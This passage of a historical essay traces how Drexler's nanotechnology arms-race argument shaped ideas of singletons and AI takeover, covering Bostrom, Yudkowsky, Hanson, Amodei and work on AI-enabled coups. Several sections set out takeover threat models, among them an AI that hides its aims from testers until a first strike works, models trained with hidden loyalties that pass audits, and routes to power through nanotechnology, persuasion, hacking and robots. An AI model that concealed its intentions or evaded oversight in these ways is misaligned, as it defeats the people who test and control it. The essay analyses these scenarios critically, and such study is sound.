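Bostrom broadened the idea in later posts. In November, he wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds and could adopt almost any goal, including leaving people free to pursue their own. Peter McCluskey, another member of the list, replied that this amounted to a "noncoercive world government", and that the oddness of the phrase probably reflected how hard it would be to achieve. Bostrom answered with the example of uploads, whose world a singleton could arrange so that they were physically unable to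 hurt or rob one another. That would remove the need for police, but someone would still have to decide beforehand what counted as harm.

In the same year Bostrom contributed to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to Vinge's essay. He argued that either superintelligence or nanotechnology would soon lead to the other, and that there might not be several competing agents afterwards. In that case, he thought, the world would tend to settle into whatever state best satisfied the values of the people who built the first superintelligence, provided they made no serious mistake.

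By 2005 Bostrom had dropped the claim about timing. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would *eventually* form a singleton. Bands had grown into chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he expected the trend to continue. One example he gave of a singleton was a democratic world republic. Another was a moral code that told its followers to favour one another, which could become universal once enough people joined. He thought better surveillance and lie detection would make a singleton easier to form, and that cryptography might make it harder.

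His main argument for a singleton was that it can solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot. It could end arms races and prevent a race to colonize space, which Hanson had modelled, in which groups waste resources trying to get ahead of each other. If people set up a good singleton before a breakthrough, they might also share the benefits more fairly than a group that made the breakthrough alone.

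The main drawback of a singleton is that nobody outside would be left to correct it. When a state stagnates today, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants, intervene, or show its people a better example. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might, for this reason, keep a variety of societies within it. That could help if the singleton made mistakes about how people should live, but not if it became determined to suppress the variety.

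### Why an AI might not hold back

The American government did not use its nuclear monopoly to take over the world, and Bostrom asked whether a later leader would show the same restraint. *Superintelligence* lists several things that can hold a leader back, including limited ambitions, confusion, coordination problems, and the drawbacks of a takeover. He argued that most of these would restrain an AI less than they restrain people.

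The first difference is in attitudes to risk. Bostrom observed that a state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of expanding tenfold. The gamble breaks even only for an agent that values every unit of territory equally. If value grew with the square root of territory, the chance of success would have to be about 32 percent to break even. People and governments mostly value extra resources less the more they have, but an AI with an open-ended goal might not. People also follow rules, such as a rule against starting wars, that stop them from taking even favourable bets. An AI would follow such rules only if its makers had succeeded in giving them to it.

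Human conspirators also have to fear one another. In Bostrom's example, 60 people out of 100 seize power and disenfranchise the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could do the same to the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could turn on the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI, or many copies of one AI with the same goal, would not face this risk.

The argument is about an AI that acts for itself. If the AI obeys its owners, most of the human reasons for hesitating apply again. The main exception is the need for accomplices, because a few people with obedient AIs might not need them.

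### Total tech wars

Hanson accepted that some technologies could make one group very powerful, but he objected to planning for it. Hanson (2008) pointed out in *Total Tech Wars* that any new technology creates winners and losers, so people can present any of them as a war. Such a war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists", because a side that believes the other wants total victory stops cooperating, stops tolerating dissent and puts everything into the fight, and the other side then has to do the same.

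He added that governments have wasted a lot of money on technology races because they overestimate the value of being first. In most conflicts today, the winners hardly hurt the losers, since both live under a system of peace and property. He wanted the makers of uploads to seek profits and come to depend on one another, expecting other firms to do the same.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that attitudes matter only for some technologies. He described three cases:

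| Kind of technology | If groups share their progress | If they keep it private |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Fairly steep | Nobody dominates | One group pulls ahead and dominates |
| With cliffs | One group may still be able to take over | One group may be able to take over |

A belief in total war can be self-fulfilling only in the second case. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology in that case and AI in the third, so by his classification Hanson's warning applies to the race that Drexler described. If the leading countries had shared their progress towards assemblers, none of them would necessarily have become dominant, and a book that told the democracies to stay ahead could have made sharing less likely. Yudkowsky's table does not cover Drexler's objection that sharing would leave both sides armed and afraid.

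Yudkowsky used two payoffs to illustrate the choice a leading AI would face. An AI that doesn't share human values and is the only one with nanotechnology might get 10 units of what it wants by trading with people, and 1,000 by taking over. If failure is worth nothing, taking over is the better bet whenever its chance of success is above 1 percent. Hanson agreed that an AI would fight if it saw itself in a total war, but he had not yet heard a good argument that AI belonged in the third row.

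The next day, in *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky defended the outcome itself. He wrote that calling a technology winner-take-all means only that it gives somebody the option of becoming a singleton. That agent might decline, or might use its power without harming or even directing anyone. He found a world without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because powers that could destroy one another would waste vast resources on defence, and nothing would stop a sadist in a remote star system from torturing huge numbers of simulated minds. He hoped that, if no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, uploads would set up a constitutional system controlled by majority vote.

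Hanson answered that a good singleton might be desirable, but that he was wary of the war it could take to create one. Telling the world that your project's AI will take over sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky protested that he cooperated with the world every time he went to a supermarket. Hanson's best reply was that even if AIs can't easily take over the world, a project announcing that its AI will do so can still frighten others into attacking it. This seems right, and it also applies to governments, which can provoke a war by seeking supremacy even if supremacy is impossible.

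### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

The two men mostly argued about how a singleton might arise. Others objected to having one at all, with the old argument that absolute power corrupts. A defender can answer that corruption is a human weakness that an AI need not share. But people would choose the AI's goals, and those people could be corrupt or honestly mistaken.

The mistake might also be permanent. Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton stable for ever. But a singleton that came to doubt itself could give up its power, whereas nobody could recall replicators already on their way to the stars. This is an argument for a singleton only if it stays able to change its mind.

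Peterson, who co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, argues against central control in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Miller and Duettmann. They argue that a takeover by one AI is at best a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. They also regard civilization as already a superintelligence, made up of people, firms and machines that mostly deal with one another by consent. In their view, engineers who know how to give the first powerful AI a safe goal should also be able to stop it from taking over and to spread its abilities among many owners.

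That might work for the first developer. It is less convincing about the second, who may not want to spread anything.

For nanotechnology, Peterson and colleagues develop Drexler's active shield into a system that no single group controls. Devices would monitor laboratories and one another, but would reveal nothing to anyone unless they detected something on an agreed list. The system's designs would be public, and all countries would switch it on at the same moment. William Binney, an American intelligence official, had tried something similar with ThinThread, a surveillance program that kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause.

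The three admit that one side might finish first and attack instead of waiting for the common date, and that fear of this gives everyone a reason to strike early. They "see no simple answer" to this problem. Once running, their system would hold an effective monopoly of force, and by Bostrom's broad definition it could count as a singleton, although one with no ruler. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who could change the system's rules, and less about whether anything should have power over the states.

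### A democratic lead in AI

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something close to Drexler's plan in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, growing quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share AI's benefits with more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining opponents were better off joining than competing. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

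In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he added that a temporary lead might become lasting, because AI can help make better AI. This is the sixth step of Drexler's argument, applied to AI instead of assemblers.

The plan answers Drexler's objection to local bans because it keeps the democracies ahead, and it does not depend on a treaty that nobody can verify. Export controls also give the coalition a tool that Drexler's leading force lacked, because AI depends on chips that only a few companies can make.

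It does much less to address Drexler's objection to an all-out effort by one side. Drexler wanted the democracies to be strong without appearing to threaten anyone, so that opponents would see no advantage in attacking. Amodei's coalition would openly seek superiority and try to isolate its adversaries. The offer to share benefits softens this, but a government that expects to lose its independence may not be swayed by cheaper medicine. Hanson's warning also applies, because Amodei's essay is public and China can read it.

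Drexler also wanted the leader to use its lead to proceed cautiously. Parekh estimates that the United States is nine months ahead of China, which might be enough time for some careful work. But the American companies are only a few months ahead of one another, so a company that spent nine months on safety would be overtaken by a domestic rival. The democracies could use their lead for safety only if the companies agreed to slow down together or a government made them.

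### One project for everyone

A different proposal is to put the most powerful AI into a single international project. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly if an international agency took control of uranium and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have been unable to veto punishments for violations. Bostrom writes in his book that Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted.

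In 2025 Forethought, a research organization, suggested Intelsat as a more modest model. The United States and ten other countries set up this consortium in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, which at first gave the United States a majority. Other countries joined for a useful service and some influence, and the United States accepted limits on its control in exchange for partners. An AI project modeled on Intelsat would be closer to an American-led coalition than to a world agency.

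A single project could answer Drexler's objection to joint development. The two gunmen in his analogy are dangerous because each has a gun. If the members own one system together and none can take a copy, no member has a separate system to use against the others first. But the members would have to trust the project's security completely, since a copy of an AI model is just a file.

The project would still have to deal with everyone who stayed outside it. Drexler doubted that anyone could find a secret laboratory, and he extended this to AI, where a breakthrough might come from "some hacker in a basement". For now, the strongest models need large data centres, which are easier to find than assemblers would be, but better algorithms are steadily weakening this check. The more effectively the project excluded competitors, the more closely it would resemble a singleton, with a voting formula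 as the main protection against tyranny.

### Seizing power from inside

All these plans treat the leading force as a unit. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought asked what a small group within it, such as the heads of a company or a government, could do. In the past, anyone who seized a state needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and coups often failed because too many of them refused. If AI can do those jobs, a few people might be able to seize a state without their cooperation.

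The paper describes three ways this could happen. AI systems in the army or government might be openly loyal to one leader, whereas human staff would owe loyalty to the law. Someone might train a hidden loyalty into a system, which would pass its tests and serve that person after a government had deployed it widely. Or a small group might have sole access to the most capable models and use them to plan, hack or design weapons before anyone else could respond. Hidden loyalties are especially hard to deal with because a system with one could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on.

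The proposed remedies resemble Drexler's checks and balances. Developers would train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the strongest systems. Military AI would have to follow the law even when a commander told it not to. In January 2026 Anthropic adopted a version of the first remedy. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its AI to behave, Anthropic asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic.

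Drexler asked whether anyone could trust a conquering power, and this work extends the question to democracies. Amodei has moved in the same direction. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he still wanted democracies to use AI for their defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He also listed AI companies among the groups that might misuse AI to take power.

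Training a model to refuse harmful requests from its own company is a weak check on that company, since whoever controls the training can remove the refusal. Wider access is harder to reverse, but it conflicts with keeping dangerous models away from criminals and foreign spies. The companies that Mills described were considering keeping their strongest models for internal use. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but also give a few insiders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

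## Nanotechnology as the means by which an AI would take power

Unlike human insiders who used AI to seize power, an AI that tried to take power for itself would have no body, and it would run on computers that people own, maintain and can turn off. In the best-known accounts of how it might succeed anyway, it invents the nanotechnology that Drexler described.

### Hands and electricity

Such an AI would have to stop people from switching it off and then keep its own computers running. A weapon that killed everyone would solve only the first problem. Power stations would fail without their operators, nobody would replace broken chips, and the AI would soon stop running.

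An AI could use assemblers both to overpower people and to replace their labor, because the same machines could build solar cells, computers and robots from common materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists nanotechnology alongside bioweapons and drone swarms as destructive technologies that AI might bring. All three could kill people, but only nanotechnology could also take over the work that people do.

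Yudkowsky gave another reason, speed, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). Like Drexler, he argued that a mind could run a million times faster than a human one. To such a mind, a three-day delivery would seem to take about 8,200 years. He compared the mind to a human civilization locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. He argued that its people would put all their ingenuity into getting faster arms.

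He called the goal "rapid infrastructure", meaning a way to act on the world quickly and on a large scale. Nanotechnology fits because molecular machines would work fast and could copy themselves.

### Four versions of the scenario

In Yudkowsky's 2008 example, the AI designs biological molecules, gets commercial laboratories to make them, and has an unsuspecting person do the little manual work required. The molecules form a crude machine, which builds a better one, and so on up to full nanotechnology. This follows the route from proteins to tougher materials that Drexler proposed in 1981, but an AI does the work of the research programme. Yudkowsky imagined that the process might take about a week once the AI could design proteins.

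He treated the need for fast infrastructure as essential and the rest as illustration. He wrote that there might be other ways to get it, and that an AI with 19,500 years of thinking time in that week would probably find a better one. He also warned that every detail added to a prediction makes it less likely to come true, even though people often find the detailed version more convincing.

Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence*, has four phases. Researchers build an AI that can help improve itself. It takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable than people. It then prepares in secret, hiding its aims so that nobody shuts it down, and finally acts in the open. Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's pathway as an example, but he thought people could predict the outcome "without knowing anything about the detailed means", provided the AI had no equals and nobody had arranged effective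 safeguards beforehand.

He based this on six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI with only some of them could use those to acquire others. According to *Superintelligence 8*, another part of the online reading guide to the book, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilization. By this definition, an AI with the technology research superpower can out-research the rest of the world, and it will very probably find some route to physical power. The main dispute is whether any AI will get that far ahead.

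The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that much greater intelligence might not bring much greater power. Bostrom had compared the difference between a superintelligence and a person to the difference between a person and a mouse. Davis asked whether it might be more like the difference between an elephant and a mouse, since an elephant's far larger brain has not given it control of the world.

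Yudkowsky's central claim in *AGI ruin* (2022) was that a sufficiently capable AI with even a modest connection to the world could reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". He chose nanotechnology as his "concrete example" because Drexler and others had calculated lower bounds on what it could do. In the example, "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material, replicate using sunlight and air, spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

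Nanotechnology has other uses in that essay, so it is harder to remove from the argument than the word "example" suggests. Yudkowsky treats the ability to build it as one sign that an AI is powerful enough for a single mistake with it to be fatal. He also thinks that the first group with a safe and powerful AI must perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. He estimates that within two years of the first group being able to destroy the world, five others could do so too. His example of a pivotal act is to have nanomachines destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He does not recommend this, and says it mildly overstates the power a pivotal act would require.

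A pivotal act is the last step of Drexler's argument, in which the leader uses its advantage to stop its rivals. Without fast nanotechnology, a hostile AI loses its quickest weapon, but a well-meaning leader also loses its quickest way to stop others from building a hostile AI.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the 2025 online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends nanotechnology at length but says the idea "isn't critical" to the book's argument. In the book's takeover story, the AI has no general ability to build with atomic precision. The supplement still predicts that a superintelligence would find some technology at least as powerful. It argues that an AI with a lead of "mere months" could use such technology to destroy all its competitors, human or machine, which is close to what Drexler expected of his leading force.

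The speed in this version comes from Freitas, who calculated that airborne replicators could consume all life on Earth in less than three days. The supplement treats his figure as a middling estimate, because some of his assumptions were too cautious and others may not have been, and suggests the true minimum might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Binder's work on solar power, which could not rule out doubling in several days, makes the slow end of that range look more likely.

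Between 2008 and 2025 the essential claim broadened from the idea that an AI would need fast infrastructure to the prediction that it will find some way to win. The broader claim is harder to refute, because showing that one route fails leaves all the others. It is reasonable to predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves, because grandmasters have beaten beginners many times and both players start with the same pieces. There is no such record of AIs taking power, and an AI running on someone else's computers would start with hardly any resources.

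### The trouble with diamond

Vague physics has bothered some people in this community for years. *For FAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that phrases such as "cracks protein folding" leave out so much that they set off every "crackpot alarm". In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale published a much more detailed critique of the diamondoid bacteria.

The physicist could find no use of the phrase before a post by Yudkowsky in September 2021. But researchers had already worked on the underlying idea of building diamond-like structures by pressing atoms into place. Freitas and Merkle were the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, an early-2000s project that aimed to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

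Nearly all of its work was theoretical. In one paper the researchers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small cannot grip by friction, so it must bond to the atoms, hold them against the surface until they bond there too, and then pull away. The physicist compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping it off. In the simulation the atoms bonded to the surface easily, but coming away with the tool took less energy than staying on the surface. A tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time.

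In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which the physicist found hard to believe. Another difficulty was that two tools could fuse if they touched, or one could pull hydrogen atoms off the other, and a factory would need huge numbers of tools working close together.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. Researchers who damage a probe on silicon can often repair it by pushing it gently into the sample, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to repair the probe on a metal surface and then bring it back. Moriarty's team moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force alone. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

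The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if they were possible at all, and that they would probably not be made of diamond. The optimists' past forecasts give some reason for caution. Drexler's rough forecast in 1995 was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

The physicist's claim that placing even a single pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard is now out of date. In 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed such pairs repeatedly, though on silicon and in patterns millions of times smaller than an assembler.

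### Could an AI think its way past the laboratory?

The 60-year guess assumes human researchers. The supplement predicts that superintelligent AI will think at least 10,000 times faster than people, which would give it 190 years of thought in a week. It also says that developing nanotechnology would mostly require thought, with a fairly short period of testing. The physicist expected experiments to limit the speed of progress, because somebody must order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong.

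Simulation could replace some experiments, but simulating atoms accurately takes an enormous amount of computing. The head of a molecular nanotechnology company, commenting on the critique, wrote that existing software was nowhere near precise enough to plan reliable placements in diamond. The methods that might be precise enough need computing that grows as the seventh power of the system's size. Doubling the size therefore takes 128 times the computing, and a million times the computing allows a system only about seven times as large. Some approximations need less computing, and AI is improving them, but researchers need experiments to learn where they can trust them.

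The physicist also saw a dilemma for an AI that has to work in secret. It can use ordinary laboratories and wait for the people who work there, or it can first get people to build a laboratory that runs without them, which would probably take years.

Another commenter thought this underestimated what a million superintelligent AIs could do together. With a cooperative country supplying labour, they might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. The commenter gave them about a 50 percent chance of producing some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 percent chance of producing one made of diamond. Both sides admitted they were guessing. They disagreed mainly about how long it would take, and agreed that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible if it can be made of any material. The physicist was more than 95 percent confident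 of this.

### The reply from biology

Yudkowsky replied briefly that he had mostly switched to the phrase "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people focus on the lack of a known way to build diamond. The physicist answered that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds too.

The supplement explains that a protein's chain has strong bonds along its length, but the forces that hold the folded chain in shape are much weaker, at best about a tenth as strong as the bonds in diamond. A machine with strong bonds throughout could be far tougher than a cell.

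Cells also provide the main argument that such machines are possible. Algae already copy themselves using sunlight, and in other organisms proteins make harder materials, such as bone and wood. The supplement argues that engineers could go well beyond this because evolution can't easily make several changes at once if each is useless alone. If a feature needs five genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five, whereas an engineer can put the five parts together deliberately.

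This is fair evidence that better replicators than cells can exist, but much weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could design them. Algae have also had a very long time to take over the world, but shortages of light and nutrients, and organisms that eat algae, have prevented it. To take over the world, a replicator would have to escape those limits as well as copy itself.

Softer materials would also lose some of the advantages of Drexler's machines. As one participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out, the stiffness of diamond is meant to let a machine put every atom exactly in place. Without that stiffness, the parts drift, each step works only some of the time, and the system needs constant repair, much as a cell does. An AI that started from biology might therefore get something that multiplies but can't make computer chips.

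Protein design has advanced much further than atom placement. When Yudkowsky first described his pathway, critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold. He was right on that point, since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could do it for most natural proteins by 2020. In *AGI ruin*, he remarked that he had heard the objection less often since then. Researchers can also design new proteins for chosen purposes, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. This bears out Drexler's 1981 bet on designed proteins. But a programmable machine needs many parts that move and work together in the right order, and designing one requires more than predicting the shape of each part.

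### Taking the assembler away

If nanotechnology is impossible, or would take even a superintelligence decades to develop, the AI would have to rely on the other superpowers Bostrom describes and on ordinary machines.

| Route | Speed | Secrecy | Need for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblers | Days or weeks once they work | Good until the attack | Almost none after the first machine |
| Persuasion | Minutes for one person, years for a country | Anyone it approaches might report it | Complete, since people do all the work |
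| Cyber operations | Hours or days for an attack, longer to prepare | Good until the damage shows | People still run and repair the machines |
| Ordinary robots | Years | The factories are visible, but the AI's purpose may not be | Falls as robots build and repair robots |

An AI that used persuasion or hacking to take power would still depend on people. Officials it talked into obeying it could change their minds. It might shut down an electricity grid, but its own data centres need electricity. If it took control of a chip factory's computers, it would still need the factory's staff.

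Robots could end the dependence, but slowly. If production of humanoid robots kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level, it would still take almost five years to reach 10 million a year. The robots would also have to run mines, power stations and chip factories well enough to keep replacing themselves.

The extra time makes secrecy much harder. Suppose a plan needs 100 human helpers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of realizing what is happening and reporting it. If the plan takes a week, the chance that nobody reports it is 98 percent. If it takes five years, the chance is less than 1 percent.

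The advantage of being first also shrinks with time. The leading American AI companies are only a few months apart, so an AI with a five-year plan would soon have rivals as capable as itself. It would have to defeat them, make a deal with them or persuade people to shut them down. People could also have used earlier, weaker AIs to prepare defences.

Yudkowsky considered two cases in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic. If the first powerful AI can do catastrophic damage alone, its makers must make it safe on the first try. If it can't, and most AIs are safe, the safe ones might restrain the few that aren't. Researchers could then learn from one another's mistakes, and laws could require them to publish their safety plans or punish them for the harm their AIs cause. He thought the first case more likely, largely because he expected sudden jumps in intelligence and fast routes to nanotechnology.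 Anyone who doubts both of those expectations has good reason to give the second case more weight.

A slow takeover could still succeed if the AI did not have to hide the robots. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, expects a superintelligence to avoid alarming anyone until it is confident that a first strike would work. Meanwhile, it would acquire more and better hardware, which companies would build for profit because people already want more chips and robots. The AI would need to hide only its intentions, and it would not need helpers who knew of any plan.

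This version requires much less brilliant engineering, but people would have to keep giving AI control of factories, power stations and weapons for years, and their tests would have to keep missing its aims. Besides testing, they could keep some of those systems under human control, or use AIs with different training to check one another. None of these precautions would help much against an AI that could build a working assembler in a week.

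## How far the assembler argument shaped ideas of AI takeoff

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used Drexler's technology to describe how an AI might take power. Whether the argument about AI takeoff also came from Drexler's argument about assemblers is a historical question. The best evidence is a document in which someone arguing about AI cites Drexler or uses his terms. The fact that the same people made both arguments is weaker evidence. Similarity between the arguments is weaker still, since people often have similar ideas without reading one another.

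### What the documents show

In his November 1996 letter about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky already treated it as a step towards better minds. He doubted the world would ever resemble Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which nanotechnology is part of everyday life, because he expected the era of "merely human intelligences" to end before the technology became so familiar. But his three-year timetable to infinite computing power required only computers that did research, and did not mention assemblers.

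Hanson challenged that timetable in 1998. Yudkowsky replied that with a computer as powerful as a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He based that speed on "fast infrastructures", whose existence he accepted on Drexler's authority because he had only an amateur's grasp of the physics. He also wrote that humanity already had the resources for a Singularity even if no other field advanced. His predicted speed therefore depended partly on Drexler's work, but he thought AI could lead to a Singularity without it.

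Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that nanotechnology began to frighten him during a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether attack would be easier than defence in a world with assemblers. Some of his fellow enthusiasts trusted impregnable diamond walls to protect them, and he pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had realised, for the first time, that the human species might not survive. He decided to develop AI as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, but he admits that he had already been planning to do this and that only the reason was new.

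The new reason gave Yudkowsky a deadline. In January 1999 he wrote that he would not ask for more time, although he was only 19, because "Zyvex won't wait", referring to a company trying to develop molecular nanotechnology. A year later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) started from Drexler's published guess of 2015 for nanotechnology and moved it up to about 2010 because of recent progress. Without a special effort, he expected AI in 2020 and uploads in 2040. He thought uploads could not possibly arrive before nanotechnology, but AI might if somebody brought it forward by ten years, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010.

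He expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened, and Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* was among the arguments that had convinced him. He defined the goal as at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe, which is close to what Drexler wanted from a leading force.

The same document contains the clearest case of someone applying part of Drexler's argument to AI. Yudkowsky proposed "design-ahead" of a self-improving AI, which extended Drexler's idea of a backlog of designs to include a mind. Programmers would write the AI before any computer could run it, so that it would be ready when assemblers produced nanocomputers. It would make up for its lack of intelligence with enormous searches, as the chess computer Deep Blue had done. The time between nanotechnology and superhuman AI would then shrink to little more than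 the time it took to build the first nanocomputer. He thought this was the most effective way to prepare for the possibility that nanotechnology came first.

Yudkowsky also wrote that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". He looked at the Foresight Institute's board when planning his own institute and thought an endorsement from Drexler might help.

By July 2000, when he and others founded the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), Yudkowsky no longer expected nanotechnology to transform the economy overnight. He guessed that its first materials would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram and that prices would fall tenfold a year. At that rate, they would reach a dollar a kilogram in six to nine years. He was writing about the economy and may still have feared a sudden military use. But he did not slow his plans for AI. That autumn the institute gave 2008 or 2010 as its best guess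 for a superhuman AI. If his belief in a fast takeoff had rested mainly on a sudden assembler breakthrough, he should have become less confident in it.

Bostrom relied on Drexler in a similar way. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he ranked the sudden ways humanity might end, roughly by probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He argued that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, because it could help build defences against dangerous replicators, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. If each technology carries a 20 percent chance of extinction when it arrives, and a safe superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving when superintelligence comes first and a 64 percent chance when it comes second. Bostrom repeated the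 argument in *Superintelligence*, although that book was about the danger from AI.

Fear of assemblers therefore gave people a reason to hurry AI development and helped Yudkowsky set the date. The idea that an AI could improve itself came from elsewhere. When Yudkowsky discussed its history in 1999, he credited Good and Vinge.

### The same people

In *California Dreamin'*, the historian Patrick McCray (2012) uses the word "visioneers" for people who combine a vision of a transformed society with detailed engineering studies and also promote that vision. His main examples include Drexler and Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed self-contained space colonies and employed the young Drexler as a research assistant. Drexler and Peterson recruited the Foresight Institute's first members from the space movement, and programmers from Silicon Valley soon joined them. McCray describes such groups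 as "textual communities", whose members shared a set of books and articles, including *Engines of Creation*, and argued over them in newsletters and e-mails.

Ideas also passed from AI to nanotechnology. Minsky, who wrote the book's foreword, later supervised Drexler's doctoral work. A professor of computer science sponsored the nanotechnology course that Drexler taught at Stanford in 1988. American publishers chose *Nanosystems* as the best computer science book of 1992. Peterson told McCray that programmers loved the thought of doing with atoms what they already did with bits. The assembler argument developed among people with these ties to computing, so its resemblance to an argument about AI is unsurprising.

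The institutions also overlapped. In 2001 the Foresight Institute reported that the Singularity Institute had become a tax-exempt charity, and credited "Senior Associate Eliezer Yudkowsky" with sending in the news. Senior Associates had pledged the Foresight Institute five years of support. Yudkowsky also wrote the paper on self-improving AI that opened the Foresight Institute's blog in 2000. In his 1997 paper on the arms race, which is in the Foresight Institute's archive, Gubrud names "advanced artificial general intelligence" alongside assemblers as a threat to world order. Historians of AI often credit that paper with the first use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence".

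Moving in the same circle gave AI takeoff theorists ample opportunity to borrow from the assembler argument, but it doesn't show that they did. Many members of that circle also wanted their bodies frozen after death, and cryonics isn't generally considered a source of the theory of AI takeoff.

According to McCray, cryonics supporters had been freezing bodies since 1967 without much idea of how anyone would revive them. In the mid-1980s they found an answer in Drexler's proposed cell-repair machines. They already believed that revival would be possible, and nanotechnology gave them a possible method. Something similar seems to have happened with AI. Good had described a machine that becomes far more intelligent than people, but that left open how a computer program could quickly affect the physical world. Drexler's machines were the obvious answer.

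In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky discussed nanotechnology before AI and called it the simpler and less worrying case. He may have started with it because it was easier to explain, rather than because he thought of it first. His 1996 letter already described the runaway in computing.

### Telling details

A general similarity between the two arguments is weak evidence that one shaped the other, because anything that grows in proportion to its own size, such as bacteria, debts or the neutrons in Fermi's pile, can be described in much the same way. An unusual, specific detail found in both would be stronger evidence, just as a shared wrong answer suggests copying between students more strongly than a shared right one.

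Later writers on AI may have taken the idea of a millionfold speed advantage from Drexler, whose automated engineers of 1986 think about a million times faster than people. In 1993 Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly, and Yudkowsky used the same factor in 2008. Vinge was replying directly to Drexler, who had argued that people could safely use a superhuman AI's results if they confined it or built rules into it. Vinge thought that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

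But anyone who compares the speeds of signals in nerves and in wires will get a ratio of about a million, so a writer could arrive at the number without having read Drexler. Both writers also mention EURISKO, Lenat's program that won the war game. Drexler used it as his example of automated engineering, and Yudkowsky, in his plan of 2000, called it the best existing example of a self-improving AI. But EURISKO was one of the most famous programs of its day, so this detail, like the number, would not convince a sceptic without the documents.

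### What Drexler did not have to supply

The line of thought that runs from Good to Vinge and Yudkowsky is older than Drexler's, but not completely separate from it. Good finished the first draft of his paper on the intelligence explosion in 1963, when Drexler was a child, and his argument doesn't involve assemblers. Fifty years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* still started from Good's thesis. Vinge was writing about a technological singularity by 1983, three years before Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. His 1993 essay traces the word "singularity" to John von Neumann, who had spoken of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge takes his account of the runaway from Good, but he cites Drexler for how far technology might go and for the idea of confinement.

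The idea of a first mover who must choose whether to stop everyone else comes from the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Drexler and Bostrom both knew that history and used it, which is enough to explain why they agree about what a leader might do.

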